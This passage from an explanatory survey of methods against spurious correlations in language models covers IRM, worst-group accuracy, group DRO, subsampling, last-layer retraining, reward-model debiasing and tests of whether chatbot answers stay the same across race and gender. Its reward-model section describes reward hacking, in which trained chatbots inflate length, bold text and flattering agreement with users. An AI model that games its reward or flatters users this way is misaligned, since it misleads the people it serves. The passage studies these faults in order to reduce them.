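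In the first step, each premise and hypothesis was a single letter, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. The researchers reversed a quarter of the labels and added a second letter to the hypothesis that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the added letter always indicated the wrong label. Ordinary training scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% on the test data, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100%, as the theory predicts.

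The second step used real SNLI pairs and BERT. The researchers assigned an artificial marker to each label and put one marker in front of each hypothesis. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. For comparison, they also trained a model on pairs without markers.

| Share of test pairs with the correct marker | Trained without markers | Ordinary training | IRM |
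|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| 33% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| 0% | 88.9% | 79.2% | 83.5% |

IRM relied less on the markers than ordinary training did, but when every marker was wrong it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Ordinary training also did far better than it had with single letters. Dranker and colleagues attribute this to the relative strength of the clues. A BERT model can get about 90% of SNLI right without any marker, while the marker alone gives 80%, so the model gains little by relying on it. In the toy task, they had added so much noise that the shortcut was the better clue. Many demonstrations of IRM also use a shortcut that is the better clue, which makes the problem look more severe, and IRM more effective, than they may be with real text.

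In the last step, both the sentences and the shortcuts were natural. IRM did better than ordinary training on data where the shortcut failed, but the gain was small and varied considerably with the random seed. IRM was more dependable when the shortcut was strong, the shortcut affected many examples, and the training set was large. When any of these conditions was missing, ordinary training tended to do better.

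The real sentence pairs didn't come divided into useful environments, so Dranker and colleagues had to make some. To study shortcuts in the hypothesis, they trained a model that saw only hypotheses and sorted the pairs by whether its prediction was right, wrong or close to uniform. They then mixed the groups in different proportions to create environments in which the shortcut was stronger or weaker. This works, but it requires deciding in advance that the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer. Building the environments therefore relied on knowledge of the suspected shortcut, which IRM was meant to make unnecessary.

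## Worst-group accuracy and the methods that optimise it

Instead of building environments for IRM, someone who already suspects a shortcut can record the attribute Z for each text, sort the texts by label and attribute, and score the model on each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores:

worst-group accuracy = min over all (y, z) of P(f(X) = y | Y = y, Z = z)

Suppose that half of 1,000 film reviews are positive, and that the presence of a popular actor (Z) agrees with the sentiment (Y) in 90% of them. A classifier that uses only Z gets 900 reviews right. It gets the other 100 wrong, which are positive reviews of films without a popular actor and negative reviews of films with one. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that uses the reviewer's verdict and is right 80% of the time in every group scores 80% on both measures, so it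 ranks below the first classifier on average accuracy but above it on worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined the usual groups for MultiNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each group combines one of the three labels with whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The table gives the number of training pairs in each group.

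| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 |
| No negation word | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 |

Entailed pairs with a negation word make up 0.7% of the data, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. An ordinary BERT model scores about 82% on average and about 66% in its worst group. Yet negation is a much weaker clue than the actor is in the film example. A classifier that answered "contradiction" when it saw one of the four negation words and "entailment" otherwise would get only 38% of the training pairs right.

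### What the metric assumes about causes

With two labels, worst-group accuracy is closely tied to one of the independence conditions from the theory of regularisers. Let a(y, z) be the accuracy in the group with label y and attribute z. Then

P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) = a(1, z)

P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 0, Z = z) = 1 − a(0, z)

Accuracy within each label is the same for every value of Z if and only if neither probability depends on z, which is the condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. In Veitch and colleagues' theorem, this condition applies to data in which the label produces the text, or in which selection creates a purely spurious association.

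A high worst-group accuracy means that all groups have similar accuracies, though the metric doesn't require them to be equal. If the worst group scores 95%, the others must score between 95% and 100%, so no two groups can differ by more than five percentage points. A low score is harder to interpret. A filter that misses half of all toxic comments, whoever they mention, has a worst-group accuracy of at most 50% even if it ignores Z.

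With three labels, though, a model's accuracy can be equal across groups while its predictions still depend on negation. For example, it could be right on 80% of entailed pairs with and without negation, but call the rest contradictions when there is a negation word and neutral when there isn't. Even so, worst-group accuracy measures nearly the same property that the conditional penalty encourages, which may partly explain why that penalty did well on MultiNLI and the marginal one didn't.

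Worst-group accuracy guarantees a minimum accuracy on new data only under a causal assumption. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst of them. The proportions of the groups can change, but the distribution of texts within each group, P(X | Y, Z), must stay fixed. This assumption is reasonable when the label and the attribute produce the text, as when a viewer writes a review to match a chosen rating.

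Worst-group accuracy is a less reasonable target when the text produces the label and a common cause links the label to Z. In the shop where every warm book review gets votes but a cold shoe review gets them only if it is detailed, a classifier that uses detail alone has a worst-group accuracy of 50%, because only half of the warm reviews are detailed. A rule that accepts every warm review and checks for detail only in the cold ones scores 100% in every group that has any examples. This rule therefore has the higher worst-group accuracy, even though it changes its answer when someone edits "Bad shoes!" to "Great shoes!".

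Now suppose that the shoes improve, so that half of the warm reviews are about shoes. The share of detailed reviews among the helpful warm ones rises from a half to two thirds, because warm shoe reviews need to be detailed to get votes. The helpful warm group keeps its name but contains a different mix of reviews, so the old score no longer guarantees anything. The rule that relies on warmth also starts to accept short, warm shoe reviews that nobody finds helpful. The old data had no examples of this group.

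If the dataset records product type, adding it to the group definitions can restore the guarantee, because the makeup of each group then stays the same when the mix of products changes. Otherwise, it makes more sense to check f(X) ⊥ Z directly by comparing how often the model predicts "helpful" for warm and cold reviews. Either choice requires knowing that the task is causal and confounded, which the accuracy figures don't show.

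CivilComments is the other text dataset that researchers commonly use with worst-group accuracy. It contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and records whether each one mentions any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Each comment existed before anyone judged it, so the task is causal by Jin and colleagues' criterion. MultiNLI is mostly anti-causal, but the benchmarks score both datasets in the same way.

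### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues train a model on its worst group directly, with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group DRO minimises

max over groups g of E[ loss(f(X), Y) | group g ]

Taking the worst group at every step would make training jump from one group to another. The method instead keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats the following steps:

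1. Draw a group at random, and an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to the group's weight.

For instance, suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the weights are 27% and 73%. As the model improves on the second group, that group's loss falls and its weight stops growing. Sagawa and colleagues report that training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

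If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so fixed weights can't always match it. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which group DRO finds a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6, whereas every choice of fixed weights leads to a model that fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

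Group DRO failed at first because large networks can fit nearly every training example, including those in rare groups. After 20 passes through MultiNLI, both an ordinary BERT model and one trained with group DRO classified at least 99% of the examples in their worst training group correctly. When the loss is close to zero in every group, the largest loss is no longer useful for guiding training. On new sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for the ordinary model and 66.4% for the group DRO model.

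The remedy was regularisation, which means stopping the models from fitting the training data perfectly. After only three passes through the data, an ordinary model still makes some errors on it, mostly in the rare groups, where they add little to the average loss. Group DRO distributes the errors differently. Its worst-group accuracy on new pairs was 77.7%, against 66.0% for ordinary training, and its average accuracy was 81.4%, against 82.8%. The other form of regularisation tested, a strong penalty on large parameters, helped a lot with photos but didn't help BERT.

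Sagawa and colleagues also noticed that small groups lose more accuracy between training and test data. In Waterbirds, the bird photos with correlated backgrounds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group (56 photos) and 1.0 for the largest (3,498). They therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

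*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 57.4% to 69.9% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 88.9%. The test has 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label, and they overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Group DRO can't handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups defined by the label and by whether the comment mentions any identity. This coarser knowledge was enough for most of the gain, but a comparison with simpler methods shows that the gain may have had little to do with identity.

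### Balancing the groups

If rare groups are the problem, another approach is to balance the training data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two ways of doing this. Subsampling drops examples until all the groups, or all the labels, are the same size. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group or label equally often. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

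| Method | Uses Z in training | Worst group, MultiNLI | Worst group, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Subsampled labels | No | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Reweighted labels | No | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% |

MultiNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so subsampling them removes only 309 of 206,175 pairs. The first two rows of the table therefore describe nearly the same procedure on nearly the same data, yet their MultiNLI results differ by 2.7 points. Other differences of that size in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

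Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is far too large to be an accident of this kind. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt for a clue that appears in so few examples. Equalising the groups leaves 1,521 pairs in each, 4% of the training set in total, so the model loses most of what it could have learned about inference. Reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because by then the model has seen each rare pair many times but only some of the common ones. Group DRO, by contrast, can raise a group's weight only as far as the group's loss requires.

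On CivilComments, group DRO did no better than balancing the groups, and reweighting the labels alone closed more than half of the gap between ordinary training and the best method. Only 11% of the comments are toxic, so an ordinary model can miss many of them and still be accurate overall. Giving toxic comments more weight corrects this without using any information about identity. Liu and colleagues also found that label balancing did about as well as group DRO on this dataset. A better worst-group score on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on mentions of identity.

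Where subsampling works, it is faster than group DRO and depends less on regularisation. Across the two text and two image datasets, each pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Without early stopping or other strong regularisation, subsampling lost an average of 1.5 points of accuracy, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting.

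### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the feature it should have used. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this with Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A model trained on the usual photos scored 73.8% in its worst group, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test photos with plain grey. Even a model trained without any photos of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water rose from 38.4% to 94% with the same change. That model had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the backgrounds.

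Their method divides the network into two parts. All the layers except the last turn an input into a list of features, and the last layer uses a weighted sum of those features to choose a label. They train the whole network in the ordinary way, then discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small set of examples in which all the groups are equally large. Z doesn't predict Y in this set, so giving weight to features that only indicate Z doesn't help the new layer predict Y.

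On MultiNLI, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% and lowered its average accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.1%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1% and average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Group DRO, which needs Z for every training example, had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. With the usual division of MultiNLI, the balanced set contains about 600 pairs from each group.

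This result changes the practical implications of Lin and colleagues' theorem. Even when the training data can't show which of two features is reliable, a network can learn both, so a few thousand examples with a recorded Z can be enough to identify the right one after training. This requires the same kind of knowledge as group DRO, but much less of it.

The remedy is limited because a new last layer can't use information that earlier layers have discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case with artificial images that joined an easy digit to a harder picture. When the pictures were cars and trucks, they couldn't recover the harder feature well from the network if the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, but they could if the correlation was 99%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks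 sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier on features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Apart from this later work, the figures in this debate date from 2019 to 2022, and those for text all come from BERT. They are out of date as a measure of what language models get wrong. The comparisons between methods are still informative, because each one holds the model fixed and changes only how much information about the groups the method is given.

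### Guessing the groups from a model's errors

Recording Z for a whole training set takes a lot of work. For CivilComments, it meant checking every comment for eight identities. Just Train Twice, proposed by Liu and colleagues, avoids this by training an ordinary model briefly and collecting the training examples it gets wrong. A second model then trains on the same data with each of those examples repeated, in some settings as many as 100 times. The method assumes that a model learns the spurious correlation early, so that its first errors come mostly from groups where the correlation fails. This assumption would hold in the film example, because a classifier that reads only the actor's name makes all of its errors in those two groups.

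In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. Averaged over these and two image datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues ran the method, they found no gain on MultiNLI, and on CivilComments it did no better than reweighting the labels.

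Liu and colleagues' analysis of the errors helps explain both results. On MultiNLI the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word. The first model got two thirds of this group wrong, but the group made up only 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the errors. The first model therefore got about 30% of the training pairs wrong, and nearly all of the repeated pairs came from other groups. Negation is a weak clue in this dataset, so most early errors are unrelated to it.

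The same arithmetic for CivilComments gives an error set of about 11% of the comments, which is also roughly the share that are toxic. These figures are consistent with a first model that classified almost every comment as harmless. If so, the method was in effect balancing the labels. Liu and colleagues did observe this effect in photos, where waterbirds on water were over-represented among the errors because waterbirds were rare.

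The first stage can also fail if the model trains for too long, because it then fits all of the training data and leaves no misclassified examples to repeat. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also describes this risk. On Waterbirds, the method worked when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes and did worse outside that range.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses a biased first model in a different way. Its method, called EIIL in the experiments with coloured digits, searches for the split of the training data that makes the first model's predictions least consistent between the two parts. It then passes those parts to IRM or group DRO as if they were real environments.

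Suppose, for example, that formatting matches the diagnosis in 90% of hospital notes, a symptom matches it in 75%, and the two are independent given the diagnosis. If the first model relies on formatting, the method can split the notes by whether formatting matches the diagnosis. Formatting then matches in all of one part and none of the other, while the symptom matches in 75% of each. An invariant learner will keep the symptom and drop the formatting.

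But if the first model relies on the symptom, the same procedure divides the notes by whether the symptom matches. The symptom then looks unstable while the formatting is steady at 90%, so the learner keeps the formatting. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* acknowledges that the method finds useful environments only when the first model relies on the spurious feature. This explains why Lin and colleagues found that the method did well when shape was the invariant feature and badly when colour was.

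Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, reports that environment inference improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments without group labels. Creager also varied how well colour and shape predicted the label in the digit task. When colour was the better predictor, environment inference matched or beat IRM with the true environments. When colour was clearly the weaker one, environment inference failed and ordinary training did well. To judge whether the method is safe to use, an analyst therefore has to know which feature is spurious and whether it is the stronger predictor. Real text can easily fail this condition, as in MultiNLI, where negation is the weaker predictor.

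In practice, both methods still need group labels for choosing their settings. For Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a validation set with Z recorded to choose how many passes to train the first model for and how many times to repeat the examples that model got wrong. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on photos of celebrities. Kirichenko and colleagues include environment inference among the methods that researchers tune on validation sets with many examples from minority groups.

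Idrissi and colleagues measured the same effect for every method in their comparison. Choosing settings by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy across the four datasets by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy therefore averaged about 58% for ordinary training and 54% for Just Train Twice. Reweighting the labels did better, at about 63%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that knowing Z matters more for choosing between models than for training them.

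A method can be tuned with few group labels. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scored 86.9% when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 photos, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But someone must think of the background before labelling any photos. Liu and colleagues say that the practitioner must still be aware of the spurious correlations and define the groups to match. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that anyone who has such labels train on them, not just use them for tuning.

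### Groups that nobody defined

A model can score well in every listed group and still rely on a shortcut that the groups don't capture. The four negation words used for MultiNLI don't include "not", so the contradiction "The differential will not grow" counts as a pair without negation. If a model also calls "The differential will not surprise the bank" a contradiction, the error is counted among the 66,630 neutral pairs without a negation word, where it barely affects the score. Idrissi and colleagues kept the short list so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a high score doesn't show that a model avoids relying on negation in general.

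Defining groups by more attributes quickly increases the number of groups. Three labels and five yes-or-no attributes give 3 × 2⁵ = 96 groups, many of them nearly empty. Small groups also make worst-group accuracy unreliable, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below the true minimum. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 64 groups, with 50 test examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around two thirds.

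Sagawa and colleagues tested whether group DRO needs exactly the right groups. In their photos of celebrities, blond hair was correlated with gender. They withheld gender and gave group DRO five other attributes, including lipstick, eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups when combined with the two hair labels. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups, defined by hair and gender, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method knew the gender and 37.8% for ordinary training. Group DRO can therefore achieve most of the improvement without the gender label when the list includes a close substitute for it, such as lipstick, even if other attributes are irrelevant. The experiment didn't test a list in which no attribute was related to the shortcut. More recent work uses a language model to suggest the attributes instead of relying on a person to think of them.

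One version of distributionally robust optimisation does without named groups. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. No group that makes up at least that fraction of the data can have a higher average loss, so the method protects even groups that nobody has thought of. This is the most direct answer to the objection, and in theory it requires no knowledge of the task beyond a guess at the size of the smallest group.

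In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the method improved worst-group accuracy on text only slightly, from 67.9% with ordinary training to 68.0% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 60.5% on CivilComments. The examples with the highest losses came from many different groups and kept changing during training. Some of them are probably just hard or mislabelled, and a method that protects every possible group has to account for those too. Sagawa and colleagues had given the same reason for specifying groups, arguing that without them a model is trained for combinations of examples that no real dataset would contain.

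## Reward models and open-ended answers

A chatbot produces text instead of a label, so "the same prediction" needs a new definition. Suppose a man and a woman each ask how to save for a house. Two good answers may share hardly any sentences and still give the same advice. Even when a model answers the same question twice, it will usually choose different words. Whether an attribute matters also depends on the request. A classifier can ignore actors' names in nearly every film review, but a chatbot that ignored gender in every prompt couldn't list notable female filmmakers.

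Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare what answers do instead of how they are worded. Let x and x′ be two versions of a prompt that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Let H(a) stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of an answer a. Their requirement is

P(H(a) = h | x) ≈ P(H(a) = h | x′) for every behaviour h

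This allows for different names, pronouns and phrasing. But nobody can write down H for open-ended text, as Demir and colleagues concede, so researchers can't train on the requirement directly. They have to substitute something they can measure, such as a reward model's score or the chatbot's own answer to a cleaner version of the prompt.

### How surface features earn a reward

A reward model is a program that scores answers. To train one, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

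P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

where r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices likely. The developers then use reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers with high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model they started with.

If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model can learn to give length a higher score. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, also lists bullet points and a confident tone among the surface features that reward models exploit. Reward models can exploit agreement with the user too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give the example of annotators who reward replies like "Yes, you are correct", whether or not the user is correct.

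A cue such as flattery may have caused the human label. If someone picks an answer because it flatters them, a reward model that uses the flattery to predict their choice is predicting correctly. The flattery is spurious only as a sign of the answer's quality, which nobody recorded. Wang and colleagues therefore draw a causal graph in which the true reward and the human choice are separate variables, with an arrow from the spurious attribute to the choice.

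A classifier can use a cue only where it finds one, but a chatbot in training can add the cue to its answers. In theory, the best chatbot for the usual training objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose that people choose the answer that agrees with the user 62% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement is then worth 0.5 points. If β is 0.1, each agreeing answer becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely relative to the others. A starting model that agrees 10% of the time ends up agreeing 94% of the time.

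*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports how Gemma2, an openly available language model, changed after training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Researchers used ordinary reward models to choose the preferred answers. Across three such reward models, Gemma2's answers became 16% to 26% longer, and its use of bold text rose by 26% to 43%.

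Length is hard to rule out because a longer answer may repeat itself or may cover a case the shorter one missed. Length resembles the enthusiasm that leads reviewers to write in more detail. Wang and colleagues also point out that the counterfactual is hard to construct, since halving an answer nearly always changes what it says.

### Causal penalties for reward models

Wang and colleagues avoid constructing counterfactuals by adding Veitch and colleagues' penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, to reward model training. They sort answers by the value of Z into bins, such as short, medium and long, and compare the scores between bins. The unconditional version corresponds to the marginal penalty, and the conditional version compares the scores separately for preferred and rejected answers.

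Their causal graph supports only the unconditional version. They add the conditional one because developers care most about getting the chatbot to produce the preferred answers. Under Veitch and colleagues' theorem, the two conditions correspond to different causal structures, so testing both does not settle which structure applies.

For Z, Wang and colleagues supplied the length of each answer, whether it contained the phrase "Yes, you are right", labels for concepts in reviews such as food or price, and 60 groups of demographic terms. They then trained versions of Llama-3 8B with the resulting reward models. The table gives their accuracy at classifying the sentiment of reviews that mention a given concept, averaged over three concepts for each source.

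| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which all 50 answers showed the agreement phrase | 92.7% | 19.8% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy on Yelp reviews | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on Amazon shoe reviews | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on IMDB reviews | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

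For the review tasks, the researchers selected the training data so that every positive review was linked to one concept. Both penalties weakened the link between concept and predicted sentiment for all nine concepts. On IMDB, however, the conditional penalty brought accuracy close to chance, which would itself reduce bias. The penalty implied by the causal graph did clearly worse than the other on the agreement phrase and the shoe reviews, but clearly better on IMDB. These results support penalising a known cue, but not using the graph to choose the penalty.

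The agreement test is also narrower than it sounds, because the user in its template always suggests the correct answer. The researchers put "Yes, you are right" in front of the preferred answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected one otherwise, but the phrase is true in either case. The test therefore only requires a model to drop a stock phrase, which is easier than contradicting a user who is wrong.

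Other researchers start by specifying which qualities of an answer should matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model which qualities make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and train on pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities. They add pairs that differ mainly in spurious features and label them as ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tie fits best when both answers have the same score, so each tie encourages invariance to the spurious features, much as Garg and colleagues' penalty on edited comments did. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* also proposes training on ties to reduce length bias and excessive agreement.

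*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well an answer fits the intention behind the prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the answer. It then adds this measure to the reward model's training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose by 3.6% for a model with 9 billion parameters. The method doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it assumes that fit with the prompt is a large part of quality.

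Removing one cue can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that fell as answers got longer. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues attribute these changes to training pressure moving from length to a correlated cue. Shorter answers also have less room for doubts and qualifications, which may explain part of the increase in confidence.

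One paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or has only moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that the newly trained chatbot writes. None of the 30 published methods the paper examined came with the evidence needed to tell whether the bias was gone. The paper recommends generating new answers and tracking length, confidence and agreement together, but someone must first identify which features to track.

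### Clean reference prompts

Some methods use the chatbot's own behaviour on a cleaner prompt as the standard. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) create the clean prompt by removing the user's opinion from the question. Given "I like answer A, but what do you think?" followed by a sum, the model should respond as it does to the sum alone. They record the model's answer to the clean prompt and train it to give that answer to the longer one. A second version trains the model to match its internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words.

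The experiments tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both versions made the models more likely to resist the suggestion, without lowering accuracy on the same questions without it. For the smallest model, matching activations raised the share of questions on which it resisted from 49% to 64%.

This training doesn't require people to supply correct answers, but the model must already behave well on the clean prompt, or it will learn to be consistently wrong. People also have to choose the clean prompts and the cues, and those choices rest on the causal assumption that a user's opinion doesn't affect the correct answer. That holds for sums, but if a user says they like spicy food and then asks for a recipe, the answer should reflect that preference.

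*Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) tests models that rate teaching from classroom transcripts. It uses a different clean prompt, which contains only the transcript and the rating question. The other prompt adds a note, such as one about the teacher's qualifications. Switching from an unfavourable note to a favourable one moved ratings by up to 1.48 points on a seven-point scale, and telling the model what rating the user had given moved them by up to 2.82.

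The three commercial models tested often reacted more strongly to the notes than four small open ones did. But the small Llama models' ratings mostly had no significant correlation with experts' ratings, so these models may have reacted less to the notes because they also made less use of the transcript.

A certificate may well make someone a better teacher. Nam and Demszky claim only that it shouldn't change the rating once the model has the transcript. If the rating measured how well the person usually teaches, the certificate would be useful evidence. An analyst therefore has to know exactly what the rating measures before calling the certificate a spurious cue.

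The method has a model write its reasoning with and without the note, then uses DPO to train it to prefer the reasoning it wrote without the note, even when the note is present. DPO alone often produced a model that gave every transcript the same rating, so the method also includes training on expert ratings. Averaged over the four small models, the effect of the notes fell by 84%, and the rank correlation with expert ratings rose by 52%. The training notes covered only teaching experience, while the tests also included other kinds of information about teachers. Unlike consistency training, this method needs someone to provide labels for the task itself.

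### Prompts that differ in race or gender

Demir and colleagues object that a clean prompt doesn't always exist and that close matching penalises harmless changes, such as a different pronoun. They compare two prompts with each other and treat neither as the reference. Of the 2,582 pairs in their dataset, 1,636 contrast a black person with a white person and 946 contrast a woman with a man. The prompts come from four public collections of health questions, general requests and facts about public figures.

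The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, another language model, checked them and labelled each one according to a written policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | What the policy asks of the two answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use race or gender, because it changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers |
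| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answers must list different people, or if the attribute changes a health risk or the resources available.

Demir and colleagues tested whether the reward model they used, Skywork, was itself invariant to the race and gender mentioned in a prompt. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black one, and higher by about the same amount for a man instead of a woman. That shift is harmless in GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning they used, which samples several answers to one prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answers are above average. But answers also scored higher under the prompt they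 were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This does affect training, because it rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to the group.

The experiments tested four ways of connecting the two prompts, each combined with the ordinary reward. Response Matching penalises differences in next-word probabilities when the same partial answer follows each prompt. It is the strictest of the four because it counts a changed pronoun as a difference.

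Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under its own prompt and again under the other prompt, after a simple program swaps words such as "he" and "she". The chatbot's reward is the average of the two scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it earns a higher reward than one that scores 5 and 5, even though the first answer depends much more on the group.

Reward Expectation Matching penalises the gap between the average scores μ and μ′ of the answers to the two prompts:

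½ (μ − μ′)²

This approach is weak because scores for different prompts have no common scale. If the reward model adds a point to every answer written for a man, equally good answers will differ by one point, and training will change them for no reason.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. With a and a′ for answers to x and x′, and τ for the program that swaps the words, it minimises

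½ (E[r(x, a)] − E[r(x, τ(a′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, a′)] − E[r(x′, τ(a))])²

The extra point now appears in both terms of a subtraction, so it cancels. Equal average scores still don't guarantee equal advice, because a warm answer and a technical one can earn the same score.

### Results in forced choices and free text

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that mention no people. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on the invariant pairs, once with ordinary GRPO and once with each of the four objectives.

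The starting model treated the groups alike but wasn't helpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but widened the gaps between groups. The GRPO-trained model had the largest difference between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest scores for free text. Three language models scored the free text on whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same for another group, and whether the answer made unprompted remarks about race or gender. All four objectives slowed the loss of invariance and reached a similar general reward. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the best free-text scores, but none of the four restored the starting model's invariance.

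Response Matching did well in forced choices but much worse in free text. In one pair of prompts, one was about the role of a male change management executive and the other about the role of a female one. Both answers began with similar job descriptions, but the answer about the woman also included claims that she champions gender inclusion and that women have stronger empathy. Small differences in word probabilities can add up in this way. If each word has a 1% chance of starting such a digression, a 300-word answer has a 95% chance of containing at least one, while a one-word yes-or-no answer has a 1% chance.

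BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, was even less informative. The free text of the model trained with ordinary GRPO had become worse on every measure, yet the model looked less biased on BBQ than the starting model did.

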